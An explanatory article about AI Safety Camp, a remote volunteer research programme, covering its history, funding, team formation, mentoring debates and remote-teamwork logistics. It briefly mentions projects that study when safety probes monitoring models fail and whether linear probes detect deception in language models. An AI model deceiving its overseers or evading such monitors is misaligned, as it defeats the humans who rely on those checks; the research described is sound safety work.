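# AI Safety Camp: learning AI safety research in small remote teams

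## What AI Safety Camp is and how its format developed

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a volunteer research programme for people who want to start working in AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Participants join a small team, work part-time on one project for about three months, and present their results at an online event. Each team has a project lead (called a "research lead" in earlier editions), who proposed the project, picked the team and guides the work. The camp began in 2018 as a ten-day retreat on Gran Canaria and now runs online once a year. Its eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026.

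The entry *AI Safety Camp* on the EA Forum, a forum of the effective altruism movement, describes the camp as a non-profit initiative for students and early-career researchers. In a recent appeal for donations, the organisers also mention newcomers from law and hardware design, and from places such as India, far from the field's hubs in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

AI Safety Camp welcomes both projects that try to make future AI safe and projects that try to stop its development. The teams it advertised for 2026 included one that would study when "probes" (simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behaviour) fail, and another that would simulate a market in permits for large training runs. A third planned a YouTube channel of short videos on the loss of control over AI, and a fourth wanted organisers for nonviolent resistance to superintelligence.

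### The first camp

Linda Linsefors wanted to work alongside other AI safety researchers but was not sure how to find them. In November 2017 she went to Effective Altruism Global, a conference in London, to look for a "multiplayer solution", as she called it, that would also help others in her position. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath overheard her talking about the plan and wanted to take it further. She met Remmelt Ellen while couchsurfing, and the two set up a Facebook group through which Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson found the project. The core team formed within a week.

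The organisers planned a pilot for a dozen people in a holiday apartment in April 2018, followed by a full camp in July. But 32 people applied, most of them with strong applications, so the organisers booked an entire hostel in Las Palmas and held the full camp in April instead. They accepted 25 applicants, four of whom could not come. The participants formed five teams and prepared online for roughly six weeks so that they would not need to read papers during the ten days on the island.

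The camp had no teachers. The organisers expected participants to arrive already convinced that the problem mattered and to know enough collectively to do research, though not everyone needed experience. Some teams got comments on their proposals from senior researchers, but many of the experts the organisers approached were slow to reply. Writing before the teams had chosen topics meant contacting many of the wrong people, but waiting risked getting replies too late.

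Linsefors puts the total cost at €11,572, or about €550 for each of the 21 participants, excluding some items that the organisers paid for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, gave a little under half of the donations, and private donors gave the rest. Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and did not want to lead another camp soon, so some participants took over and planned the second one, in Prague that October.

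### Moving online and reversing the order

The camp later moved online, so it no longer needs a hostel, and people can take part without leaving home or giving up a job. But teams have less contact with each other. At a retreat everyone eats in the same dining room, whereas most online participants are too busy with their own project and the rest of their lives to attend the activities organised across teams. For the 2025 edition, AI Safety Camp pointed out that participants who wanted to work in person could apply to live at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, for some or all of the programme.

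A second change, to how teams form, did more to shape the present camp. The first organisers, on Gran Canaria, had already faced the problem of whether to choose people first and fit topics to them, or choose topics first and find people to suit them. They tried to settle people, topics and teams at once. They accepted applicants on the condition that each would find a team, which left them unsure of their place. One team of five split in two because its topic was too small for five people, and the organisers then recommended a limit of four people per team.

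In editions 1 to 5, the organisers admitted participants first, and everyone then brainstormed project ideas together. Participants formed teams around the ideas they liked, with the organisers' help. This was hard to coordinate, and it produced some teams whose members agreed only superficially about what they wanted to do, which may not become clear until the work is under way. Edition 6 is the only edition that has relied on mentors, experienced researchers who advise a team without necessarily doing the project work.

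Since edition 8, in 2023, the camp has started with projects and then formed teams around them. Would-be leads send in proposals, the organisers help turn them into plans that spell out what joining would involve, and the camp publishes the plans. Applicants choose among them, and each lead interviews applicants and selects the team. A lead need not be a mentor, or even the most experienced person on the project. Having a lead gives a team a direction from its first day and members who have all signed up for the same project.

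The reversal also spared the organisers a lot of work. They used to judge every applicant and then arrange the teams, but now the leads do most of that. The organisers say this let the camp grow, and the numbers are consistent with that, although the move online must have helped too, since a hostel has a fixed number of beds. Organisers still give individual feedback on every project proposal. After edition 9, AI Safety Camp called this the biggest bottleneck in the system and asked for volunteers to help with it.

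The camp gave up the chance for every participant to help invent a project, a loss Linsefors thought was worth it. A few leads have brought back some of the old practice, against the organisers' warnings, by defining the project loosely and letting the team decide what to do. One 2026 project began with the idea of scorecards to help consumers put pressure on AI companies, but according to its description, the participants would negotiate the actual plan among themselves. Linsefors was interested in seeing more of this, but thought it was harder and needed a stronger lead.

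### From proposal to final presentation

To lead a research project, applicants need at least a year of a PhD, an internship with an AI safety organisation, an earlier safety programme such as AISC itself, or comparable research experience. To lead a project aimed at stopping harmful AI development, they must have overseen similar work before or have a solid plan for recruiting teammates who have. The project idea does not have to be original, as long as the lead understands it and cites its source.

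For the 2026 edition, AI Safety Camp promised at least one call with an organiser to everyone who applied on time to lead a project, and judged proposals only after applicants had a chance to revise them. The organisers looked at four things. The first was the project's theory of change, the argument for how its success would make the world safer. The second was whether a remote team could finish the plan in three months; an ambitious lead might do better to set a smaller goal. The third was the harm the project might do, and the organisers turned down projects they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety. The fourth was whether the lead had the skill, commitment and time to avoid letting a team down.

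The calendar below is the one that the camp first announced, with one correction: it later gave team members an extra week to apply.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2025 | Applications from project leads close |
| 19 October | Leads hand in their refined proposals |
| 25 October | The camp publishes the accepted projects and opens team applications |
| 23 November (first set for 16 November) | Team applications close |
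| 21 December | Leads finish choosing their teams |
| 10–11 January 2026 | Opening weekend |
| 12 January – 19 April | Project work |
| 24–27 April (provisional) | Final presentations, probably as an online conference |

The application process for team members is shorter. Applicants read the project descriptions and apply to the ones that interest them, or fill in a generic application for all of them. Many roles, but not all, require some background knowledge. The leads then interview the applicants they find promising. The organisers have too many applicants to send each one personal comments, but for edition 10 they offered to introduce applicants to others living nearby, and did so for those who wanted it.

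Once the camp starts, teams meet weekly and members plan their own hours in between. AI Safety Camp expects every collaborator to work ten hours a week, according to its *11th edition* page. Over the fourteen weeks of project work in 2026, that comes to 140 hours a person, or about three and a half weeks of full-time work. Teams may carry on afterwards if they work well together, though the organisers advise against promising this at the start.

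### How large the camp has become

The published figures do not all count the same thing. Some give people, others teams or projects.

| Edition | Year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2018 | 32 applicants, 25 accepted, 21 able to attend; 5 teams |
| 8 (probable) | 2023 | 14 teams |
| 9 | 2024 | 159 participants; 2 staff |
| 10 | 2025 | 420 applicants, 192 accepted |
| 11 | 2026 | 27 public projects |

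AI Safety Camp lists the fourteen teams in a round-up that identifies the edition only as "this year's virtual camp". The round-up also mentions that organisers had to freeze their salaries, which suggests the year was 2023. Edition 9 had more participants and fewer staff than any earlier edition.

Project leads accepted 46 per cent of applicants in edition 10, well below the first camp's rate but high for the field. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory of routes into AI research, relays an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept 3 to 10 per cent of applicants and part-time remote ones about 20 per cent. AI Safety Camp's organisers regard their higher rate as a virtue and do not want to turn people away merely to gain prestige. The acceptance rate for project proposals is higher still. Before edition 11, the camp reported that one organiser had assessed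 31 proposals and accepted 19, while a second was preparing ten more projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI.

### The camp in December 2026

The camp is now forming teams for a new edition. Larkin lists team applications as opening on 13 November 2026 and closing on 29 November. The listing doesn't give an edition number, but this is probably the twelfth, since it is the first intake since the eleventh ended and the camp was raising money in January for a twelfth. If the organisers follow the calendar of recent years, leads will choose their teams in December and work will begin in mid-January 2027.

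The fundraising appeal for the twelfth edition lists Robert Kralisch as the contact for research projects and Remmelt Ellen as the contact for projects that aim to stop or pause AI. Ellen has helped to organise every edition except the second, and Kralisch joined for the tenth. Linsefors stepped down after the tenth edition and went back to research. Her place was hard to fill, and under the appeals for the eleventh and twelfth editions, adding another organiser depended on raising more than the basic budget.

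The camp has been short of money for several years. Three funders had given it $600,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry. The Future Fund gave the most, $290,000, while Effective Altruism Funds gave $180,000 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the other $130,000. A little over a year later the money had run out. When AI Safety Camp announced the 2024 edition, it told applicants that the organisers had frozen their salaries and were volunteering. In a separate appeal, it warned that there would be no tenth edition without new funds. Donors gave just enough to pay two organisers for one more round.

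For the eleventh edition, the organisers said what they could run at each level of funding. With $15,000, they could keep ten projects going without a full programme. With $40,000, plus an estimated $21,000 left over from past camps, they could pay two organisers $30,500 each and host 25 projects. With $70,000, they could add a third organiser and host 35 projects, and with $300,000 they could also pay participants stipends and host 40. *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, records $45,115 raised. That was enough for the second level but not the third, and the 27 public projects of 2026 are close to the 25 the organisers had planned for at that level.

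The Survival and Flourishing Fund then offered to match donations dollar for dollar, up to $110,000. A first drive raised $20,000. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen sought the remaining $90,000, but the appeal had raised nothing on Manifund by late January 2026, with 41 days to go. With the match, $90,000 would have become $180,000. The first $126,000 was to cover basic costs, and the rest was to be a reserve for longer-term planning. Applications opened in November, but that doesn't show how close the camp came to its target, since it has run an edition on unpaid labour before.

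AI Safety Camp has often had no money to pay participants. The eleventh edition's budget set stipends at $1,500 for a lead and $1,000 for a team member for the whole programme. When money is available, people in poorer countries get priority because a small sum goes further there. The organisers earmarked part of the matched money for such stipends in the eleventh edition. The published budget for the twelfth covers organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing, but does not mention stipends. By comparison, MATS, the largest of the full-time programmes, pays its researchers $1,250 a week.

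## Why the camp teaches research through shared projects

Someone who has finished an introductory course on AI safety can keep studying, start a research project alone, or look for others to do one with. AI Safety Camp favours the last option, and Linda Linsefors, one of its organisers, explained why in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, a post from around the start of 2025. She thinks the camp does good in four main ways, which she lists in order of importance: learning by doing, networking, the direct output of the projects, and letting people test whether the work suits them. She warns that others might rank the four differently.

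### Learning, and then collaborators

Linsefors writes that a complete newcomer should first learn the arguments, and that there are more than enough courses, videos and reading lists for this. But at some point the newcomer has to attempt research or some other concrete project. Some people can do this alone, she writes, but many more can't, and it is easier to do together. The early camps more or less put this idea into practice.

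She also argues that some of the know-how is tacit, meaning people get it only by trying to achieve something in AI safety. She gives no example, but *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, an account of two months of solo work, contains a plausible one. The researcher found that coding and running experiments took less time than expected, while deciding what to do next and writing up the results took much longer, which is hard to learn from finished papers. The researcher learned this alone, however, so while tacit knowledge is a reason to do a project, only the difficulty of starting is a reason to do it in a team.

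Networking comes second, by which Linsefors mainly means finding people to keep working with. Online participants meet few people outside their own team, and she admits that nobody would design a networking event this way, but teammates have months to find out how they work together on a real project. The benefit is clearest for project leads who have a good idea but no reputation, because they and the people who would suit their project don't know of each other. A joint list of projects attracts more attention than a single project would, and many leads have told the organisers that they were impressed by who applied. Most projects end with the camp, but a few teams carry on. Her favourite example is AI Standards Lab, which continues a project from the eighth edition.

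Linsefors expects less from the projects' direct output. Three months of part-time work is not much, and a new team spends some of it getting acquainted. She still insists that every project aim at real impact, as much for what people learn by trying as for the result. She cites a few endorsements on a fundraising page as evidence that alumni care more about lessons and connections than about a project's output. She considers them representative, though people who endorse a fundraiser are not a random sample.

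She has little to say about testing fit, and includes it partly because other people keep mentioning it. One alumnus told her they had thought they were not smart enough for AI safety research but wanted to try before giving up. They joined the sixth edition and are now a full-time researcher.

### Other estimates of what the camp is for

In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Charlie Steiner ranked testing fit as the camp's largest source of value, after interviews with a sample of participants and mentors. Steiner, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), had expected 35 per cent of the value to come from signalling, or showing employers and collaborators what one can do, and 15 per cent from learning. After the interviews, Steiner attributed 35 per cent to testing fit, 30 per cent to signalling and 15 per cent to research output,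 with no separate share for learning.

Remmelt Ellen replied that these weights matched his impression of editions 1 to 5. He added that connections had mattered a lot to some alumni's careers, but he didn't know how to weight them separately, since they overlap with both signalling and testing fit. For the in-person editions he then had in mind, he guessed that research output would rise to 35 per cent and testing fit would fall to 15. He also said that even if a project's output was a small part of the value, a serious attempt at rigorous research helped prepare people to contribute later.

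All these percentages are impressions, and the gap between Ellen's ranking and Linsefors's is probably smaller than it looks. When Linsefors read the essay a year or two later, she wrote that it fitted her own view very well. Steiner had also wondered whether "testing fit" was the right name for something closer to "testing the waters to make it easier to jump in", which is nearly Linsefors's first reason for having the camp.

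According to the interviews, participants knew the subject, had good machine-learning or other skills, and had typically been thinking about alignment for one to three years. They were short of research experience, and Steiner compared them to people early in graduate school. They often valued what they had learned about themselves more than what they had learned about AI. Some decided that alignment research was not for them, but Steiner thought that on average the camp had made people more confident that they could contribute. Steiner concedes that it is hard to know how much of this to credit to the camp, because people who apply are already getting more involved.

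These were participants in early editions, and the camp has since taken in a wider range of people. In a January 2024 debate under AI Safety Camp's appeal for funds, Linsefors said some participants came from introductory courses and others were professionals with useful skills but little involvement in AI safety so far.

### Working alone or in a team

A newcomer working alone may be upskilling (preparing through reading, courses and exercises) or doing independent research, which aims to find something new. The last column of the table shows which advantages of a team are claimed by the camp's organisers and which are only inferences.

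| | Solo upskilling | Independent research | Team project at the camp | Who claims the team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | A course or reading list sets the tasks | The researcher has to find one | The lead proposes one and an organiser reviews it | The organisers |
| Feedback | Little without a tutor | The researcher has to ask for it | Organisers comment on the plan, teammates on the work | The organisers for the plan; inference for the work |
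| Accountability | Self-discipline | Self-discipline, and perhaps a funder | Teammates are waiting for the work | Inference |
| Dividing work | None | None without a collaborator | Members share the tasks | The organisers, for leads, who gain "extra hands" |
| Later collaborators | Few | Whoever the researcher seeks out | People known from months of joint work | The organisers |
| Freedom to follow one's own idea | Wide | Widest | Wide for the lead, narrow for most members | Nobody; Linsefors concedes the loss |

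Marius Hobbhahn had spent about a year doing independent research alongside a PhD when he wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022). He describes an apparent paradox in which people who can construct a good research agenda can often get hired, while people who can't will probably not do good research alone. In his sketch of a typical solo project, the researcher wins a grant, makes some early progress, then hits obstacles and narrows the question, perhaps twice. When the money is nearly gone, the researcher publishes something unfinished and moves on, dissatisfied.

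Hobbhahn's remedies are to write a plan of two or three pages and show it to someone senior before starting, to look for collaborators, and to commit to publishing a result even if nothing worked. A solo researcher has to arrange each of these, while the camp's format includes them, although the organiser who reads the plan may not be an expert on the topic. Hobbhahn lists AI Safety Camp among the programmes he thinks are "almost surely better" than working alone if the interests overlap. He is an alumnus of the camp, so he knows it first-hand but may be biased.

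The two-month trial supports his account of the difficulties. The researcher loved the freedom, but found it hard to pick a problem, to know when to drop it, and to avoid procrastinating with nobody to say whether the day's work was enough. Moving from home to a shared office in the second month helped a lot. The researcher had not yet tried a shared project, but expected one to help further, because partners can set priorities together and nobody wants to look lazy in front of them. Steiner's interviewees had worked in groups, and they liked doing so with some extra support and structure. In *deco's quick takes*, a Swift developer recalls being the weaker partner in pair-programming sessions on AI safety material, and says that having someone demonstrate an unfamiliar concept gave "twice the learning compared to struggling alone". That advantage depends on having a teammate who knows more,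 which the camp can't guarantee for every topic.

Some people would still rather work independently. John Wentworth (2021) argues in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that alignment researchers don't yet have the right way to frame their problems, let alone the answers, so the field needs people who aren't committed to the agenda of any senior researcher or organisation. Wentworth set his own agenda, lived on grants, and got feedback by publishing on the forum LessWrong and asking people directly. He was writing mostly for people with roughly graduate-level technical skills who already want to choose their own research direction. They would give up that main attraction of independent research if they joined someone else's project at the camp, but they could keep it by leading a project.

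Working alone also makes it easier to quit. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* describes a sabbatical spent upskilling, in which boristhebrave (2025) finished some useful work, dropped other projects quickly, and wrote up those that others could still learn from. A team member who loses faith in a project has teammates to consider before quitting. Speed also matters. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* advises individuals and small groups to choose small, feasible questions, because a large laboratory may overtake their work within weeks. At the camp, about seven months pass between a lead's proposal and the final presentation, so someone else may answer a popular question before the team finishes.

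Other people work alone for practical reasons. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Hobbhahn's post, said he had worked independently because he didn't want to move and few organisations would hire someone remotely. An online camp lets people in that position work in a team without moving, though only for three months. According to Linsefors's 2024 account, one participant in the previous edition regretted joining because they thought they would have learned more by doing something else.

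Linsefors's theory of change does not name coordination as a skill that the camp teaches. She says that learning to work together takes up time at the start and helps participants find out whether to keep collaborating. AI Safety Camp's appeal for the eleventh edition calls the camp "primarily a learning-by-doing training program", with collaboration as the method. Participants may well get better at coordinating anyway, though this is an inference and not a benefit the organisers list. Employers would welcome the skill. When MATS, which pairs newcomers with senior researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they named communicating and coordinating across teams among the skills essential for technical work.

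Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little help, have weakened one argument for working in a team, since a newcomer no longer needs several people to get the programming done. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises people doing a 30-hour project to let AI write all the code and to spend their time choosing experiments and interpreting surprises. But the people MATS interviewed said that senior engineers got far more out of these tools because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built something that had to be rewritten. BlueDot recommends questioning the model until one is confident that the code does what it should, but knowing what to ask takes some of the judgement that a beginner is trying to acquire. Agents have improved since those interviews, so the gap may have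 narrowed. Teammates now seem more useful for challenging each other's reasoning than for dividing up the programming.

### Do beginners need an expert?

If nobody on a team has done research before, teammates may miss each other's mistakes and teach each other bad habits, such as running an experiment that can't answer the question. Linsefors raised this worry herself in the 2024 debate, asking how the camp could go well when it seemed to have inexperienced mentors leading inexperienced participants. Her first answer was that leads plan and run one project, which is much easier than mentoring people in general. Organisers also help with the plan where necessary, and leads have to take an active part in the work. She thinks this largely makes up for the leads' lack of experience.

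In her theory of change, she also argues that a mentor speeds things up but can't be indispensable, or AI safety could never have started. The field has few senior people, and they have less know-how to pass on than their counterparts in a mature science such as physics. She adds that it is worth having some juniors try their own ideas, because the established ones may be wrong.

The argument from how the field started is weak, because it shows only that some people can manage without a mentor, and the founders of a field are not typical beginners. The comparison with physics is better, but it applies only to know-how specific to AI safety. Designing a controlled experiment is an older skill, and beginners can get it wrong as easily in a young field as in an old one.

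The case for apprenticeship also starts from tacit knowledge. *The Apprentice Experiment* argues that some skills are so ingrained that teachers don't notice having them and therefore can't explain them. A student picks them up by watching, trying and getting feedback, ideally every day. MATS, which built its programme on a similar belief, wants newcomers to absorb what experts know. Otherwise, it argues, the field may fill up with naive and overconfident opinions, and novices will keep making the same basic mistakes. MATS also worries that newcomers will defer to their mentors and stop questioning accepted approaches, so it has them examine their assumptions and debate with peers.

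In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report a survey in which participants rated the mentoring 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 per cent called it the most valuable part of the programme. Most participants therefore valued something else more, even though the programme was designed around mentors. MATS's *Program Overview* puts contact with mentors at one to two hours a week, plus messages, which is well short of a daily apprenticeship.

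At AI Safety Camp, mentors seem to have added less. Steiner was surprised by how little participants got from them. Most mentors put in few hours, occasionally giving advice and proofreading the final report. In the sixth edition, where mentors chose the problems, Ellen reported midway that at least half the teams had gone in directions their mentors hadn't planned. About three mentors were a little negative about the experience and three others were positive. He guessed that mentors were somewhat more likely than not to increase total research output, but that they made teams less likely to change how the field thinks. None of these sources compares similar beginners with and without an expert, so the worry about bad habits remains untested.

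Linsefors's argument about the alternatives is stronger. She argues that even after MATS has made its selections, dozens of people could still mentor and hundreds are worth mentoring. Programmes like MATS would be enough only if nobody but the very best people mattered and selection never missed any of them. MATS's own figures support her by showing that places are scarce. It accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants that winter, and Rocket and colleagues say they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Of the mentors surveyed, 95 per cent said that one more participant would reduce progress on their own projects. Among participants, 24 per cent said that without MATS they would have done independent research with no mentor. Many of the people MATS turns away would probably have no team at all if they couldn't join a team of beginners.

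Assessments of the leads and their projects have been mixed. Oliver Habryka assessed the camp's plans, probably for the 2023 edition, on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. He was unexcited by almost all the leads and their research directions, thought the leads markedly worse than in earlier years, and recommended against funding. A participant in the 2022 edition, who had just given the camp €5,000, also wrote under AI Safety Camp's appeal. This participant looked briefly at the projects for 2024 and found them no worse on average than those established mentors had proposed in 2022. Both were judging proposals, which are little evidence of what the teams went on to learn.

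Working without senior mentors can also make it harder for participants to get hired. The employers MATS interviewed relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted. A team without a well-known researcher can't supply that endorsement, and the camp doesn't give grades to make up for it. Its organisers once considered evaluating participants so that they could recommend the best to senior researchers. They decided against it, Ellen wrote, because people who felt watched might start competing with their teammates.

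## How a remote volunteer team is organised and where it breaks down

### The written plan

The lead writes a project plan before there is a team. AI Safety Camp provides a template, written after the ninth edition, and tells leads to write with a potential applicant in mind. The plan opens with a summary of 50 to 200 words, which the organisers may reuse to promote the project. The main part covers the theory of change, the assumptions behind it and the steps needed to finish the project. The organisers suggest that leads who are unsure what to write describe the first step, what could go wrong and how the team would respond, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project.

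Volunteers with about three months benefit from agreeing on a minimal version of their project, because they then know what to keep if time runs short. A team in the tenth edition worked in roughly this way, though it may not have planned to. Its field, AI control, needs a lot of experimental infrastructure, so the team began with a smaller question, whether linear probes can detect deception in language models. According to the round-up of results by AI Safety Camp (2025), this took about a month and a half and ended in a workshop submission. The team spent the next two months on extensions, such as comparing types of probe, and then started on a new control experiment.

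The lead also has to name an output, such as a blog post, paper, code repository or web tool, and explain how the team will share it. A separate part of the plan covers harm the project might do to the world. The organisers say the risk that a step proves harder than expected belongs under planning instead.

A team's plans can still change after the project starts. One team in the eighth edition reported that it had set out to study variations on an algorithm for "soft optimisation", meaning AI that pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes, but spent most of its time on the foundations and philosophy of agents (AI Safety Camp, 2023). A detailed plan can also rest on a bad premise. For the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp intends to examine projects' research assumptions more rigorously when leads apply.

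### Choosing members and dividing responsibility

The template has space for the minimum skills every member needs, the skills the lead lacks, and rarer skills the lead would like to find. For the ninth edition, AI Safety Camp also told leads that they could favour applicants with more time. Some leads also select for temperament or values. In AI Safety Camp's list of projects for 2026, one lead wrote that initiative in sharing out work and a positive attitude towards teammates would predict success. The lead of the loosely defined project on consumer pressure excluded "rationalists, transhumanists, etc.", saying that the project aimed at the values of most humans. Excluding these groups may prevent some arguments, but it also removes people who might have spotted a weakness in the plan.

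In the 2024 edition, every team had a research lead and a team coordinator, though one person could hold both roles. According to AI Safety Camp, the lead guided the research, tracked milestones and set a new course when the plan failed. The coordinator made sure meetings were scheduled and checked how members were getting on with their tasks. Both were also expected to do research like everyone else. Coordinating wasn't supposed to take much time, except on projects that needed a lot of management.

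Splitting the lead and coordinator roles lets someone with a good research idea leave scheduling to a more organised teammate. But nobody coordinates the team if the coordinator stops doing the job and the lead assumes all is well. In the later template, defined roles are optional, and a lead who delegates administration keeps "final responsibility" for the team. The lead must be ready to step in if nobody schedules the meetings, or if any other task that could hold up the whole project is left undone. A late chart may delay only one part of a report, but nobody can run the experiments until someone has prepared the data.

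AI Safety Camp has also asked for more of the lead's attention. In the ninth edition, a person could lead two projects, although the organisers advised against it. For the eleventh, they allowed only one.

Leads are responsible for running their own teams. "Your project is totally in your hands," the organisers wrote to prospective leads for the ninth edition, adding that they were "just there at the start". With only two staff, they could offer little more. In a discussion under AI Safety Camp's appeal for the eleventh edition, an organiser said that general communications and logistics took up more than half of the organisers' time.

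### The time budget

AI Safety Camp asked for at least ten hours a week in its eighth edition, five in its ninth, and ten again by its eleventh. A weekly meeting takes the same time in either case, so halving the minimum cuts the time left for other work by more than half. The table assumes that the meeting lasts an hour and that everyone works the minimum.

| | Edition 9 (2024) | Edition 11 (2026) |
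|---|---|---|
| Hours a week | 5 | 10 |
| Weeks of project work | 15 | 14 |
| Total hours per member | 75 | 140 |
| Hours in meetings | 15 (a fifth) | 14 (a tenth) |
| Hours left for everything else | 60 | 126 |
| Total for a team of four | 300 | 560 |

Four people working ten hours a week each put in 40 hours, about as much as one full-time researcher. They get less done because they have to explain their work to each other and work out where they left off after days of doing something else. A member who works five hours a week, and spends one in the meeting and another reading messages, has three left for research.

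AI Safety Camp's founders included a weekly meeting in the plan they published in early 2018. Teams would spend five to ten hours a week preparing for the retreat. They would mostly work at different times but meet once a week for a "scrum", a software development term for a short meeting in which people report progress and say what they will do next.

Some leads have done much more. In the tenth edition, the alignment researcher Abram Demski gave a talk on his research agenda most weeks and met each of his four team members individually, which comes to about five sessions a week. If each session lasted an hour, that would be about five hours, half the weekly minimum that leads must now commit. Two of the four became co-authors of the paper that the team helped revise.

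### Meeting across time zones

AI Safety Camp recruits worldwide, but its project template and calls for leads contain no advice on time zones, so each team has to find its own meeting time. The table gives three possible times in January for a team with members in four cities.

| UTC | San Francisco | Berlin | Bangalore | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | 22:00 (previous day) | 07:00 | 11:30 | 17:00 |
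| 16:00 | 08:00 | 17:00 | 21:30 | 03:00 (next day) |
| 21:00 | 13:00 | 22:00 | 02:30 (next day) | 08:00 (next day) |

A call at 16:00 UTC suits the first three cities but falls in the middle of the night in Sydney. An hour-long call fits between 07:00 and 23:00 for everybody only if it starts at 06:00 UTC, which interrupts the working day in Bangalore. A lead who wants one meeting for the whole team should therefore ask about location and working hours at the interview.

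The clocks also change during the project. In 2026 the United States moved to summer time on 8 March and Europe on 29 March. A meeting kept at 17:00 in Berlin began at 09:00 instead of 08:00 in San Francisco for the three weeks in between. India doesn't change its clocks, so from 29 March the meeting began at 20:30 instead of 21:30 for the member in Bangalore. Calendar invitations adjust automatically, but members can get the time wrong if they are only told "same time as last week".

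One solution is to meet in smaller groups. A team in the tenth edition had one subteam in the United States and another in Europe. The American members mainly worked on individual projects and met once a week to discuss them.

Much of the rest can be done in writing, since progress reports, reading notes, comments on drafts and code reviews can wait until a teammate wakes up. A disagreement about the research question, or a result that nobody understands, is better discussed on a call, because each answer changes the next question. If someone has to miss the call, the others can ask for that person's view beforehand and write down what was decided. Otherwise the person in the awkward time zone gradually becomes an assistant to those who attend.

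### Between meetings and at the end

Some of the most detailed accounts of remote teamwork at AI Safety Camp come from an early edition, evidently the one near Prague in 2018. The camp collected feedback from 21 participants, who had prepared online in teams before spending ten days together. On average, they rated the online preparation 3.33 out of 5 and the ten days in person 4.48. The comparison isn't entirely fair to remote work, since the in-person part was also full-time and included hikes and catered food.

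Several participants wanted more structure during the online phase. One thought that regular calls should be the default, rather than calls arranged as needed, and that most teams would benefit from choosing a project manager. Others suggested small compulsory deliverables, or a weekly or fortnightly report, perhaps with a Slack bot to prompt people. Another liked the independence of not being managed by the organisers. The camp's later format includes regular calls and a lead who manages the project and decides how closely to follow people's work between meetings.

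The final presentation gives everyone a common deadline. In the ninth edition, the organisers spread the presentations over four days. Teams also need to plan their presentations. One participant in 2018 was very unhappy with their team's presentation, but realised they had never told their teammates it mattered to them, and resolved to insist on at least one rehearsal next time. Another participant had two very productive days at the retreat, presented the team's early ideas, and then felt as if the work was over.

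Teams often present their work before finishing it. When the eighth edition ended, Linsefors's own team, which had studied the neurological basis of human values, still had literature to explore and expected to complete its report within a few months. Volunteers who committed only until the presentation may not be available to help write, so a team that wants to publish should start its draft earlier.

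### How many people

After the five-person team at the first camp split in two, the organisers recommended teams of no more than four. Of the 20 participants in the second camp who gave an ideal size, 14 chose four, five chose three and one chose three and a half. One person who chose four did so because it seemed fairly likely that somebody would drop out. The later template gives three to five people, including the lead, as the normal size, but allows other sizes if they suit the project.

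Over its first eight editions the camp had 251 participants in 74 teams, according to AI Safety Camp, or about 3.4 people a team. The average hides a wide range. Among twelve of the fourteen teams in the eighth edition, eight had between three and five people including the lead, two had six, one had eight and one had twelve. In the tenth edition, a team that studied how AI models process numerical time series listed 23 members. (The list doesn't show how many were still active at the end.)

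If a one-hour meeting is split evenly, each person gets fifteen minutes in a team of four, five in a team of twelve, and less than three in a team of 23. Larger teams also have more working relationships to keep up, with six pairs of people in a team of four, 66 in a team of twelve, and 253 in a team of 23.

Large teams cope by dividing into smaller ones. The Autostructures project in the tenth edition, which explored new interfaces for research, listed sixteen people, including two co-leads and two facilitators. It pursued four sub-projects in its second phase. A 2026 project on making safety evaluations more rigorous advertised eight places: three for research, three for building tools, one for outreach, and one for a manager to coordinate the others. Someone joining a project like these should ask who will be in their subteam and how often they will talk to the lead.

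### Friction and dropouts

Most of the 2018 complaints about aims go back to how teams formed. One participant said their team formed because its members' preferences matched nobody else's, which made it very hard to work together. Another avoided a couple of groups because their topics only described an interesting area and it was unclear what they wanted to accomplish. This participant wanted every team to formulate a research question before anyone joined. The camp now starts with a project and then forms the team, which avoids much of this problem except where a lead deliberately leaves the project open.

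The way teams are organised does less to address uneven commitment. During the online preparation, members travelled, moved house or were busy with other things, and at least one team became poorly coordinated. In another, nobody knew whose job it was to get the work moving. A third participant had one teammate who didn't arrive and another who lost interest. Dropouts didn't always ruin a project. One participant was struck by how much two people could do in barely seven days, though those two were working full-time in the same building.

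If one member of a four-person team leaves halfway through the camp's current fourteen weeks, the team loses 70 of its 560 hours, or an eighth. It may lose far more if only that member understood the code, so it helps to keep code and notes where everyone can use them. The remaining members can also fall back on the minimal version of the plan.

AI Safety Camp has few ways to hold volunteers to their promises. It describes stipends as a "commitment device", but has often been unable to pay them. One participant in 2018 suggested letting people switch teams after about two weeks if things didn't work out. This would help the person who switched but leave their old team a member short, unless the organisers kept a list of applicants who could still join.

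Losing a lead is potentially worse. In the eighth edition, Nicholas Kees Dupuis led a team on "cyborgism", the use of language models to extend human thinking. He fell ill right at the start and often had to put other commitments first. His eleven team members still worked on six main projects, with continuing advice from Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, an outside collaborator experienced in prompting language models. The team's summary praises the members for going "above and beyond", but GPT-4 wrote most of it, and it doesn't explain who made decisions in the lead's absence.

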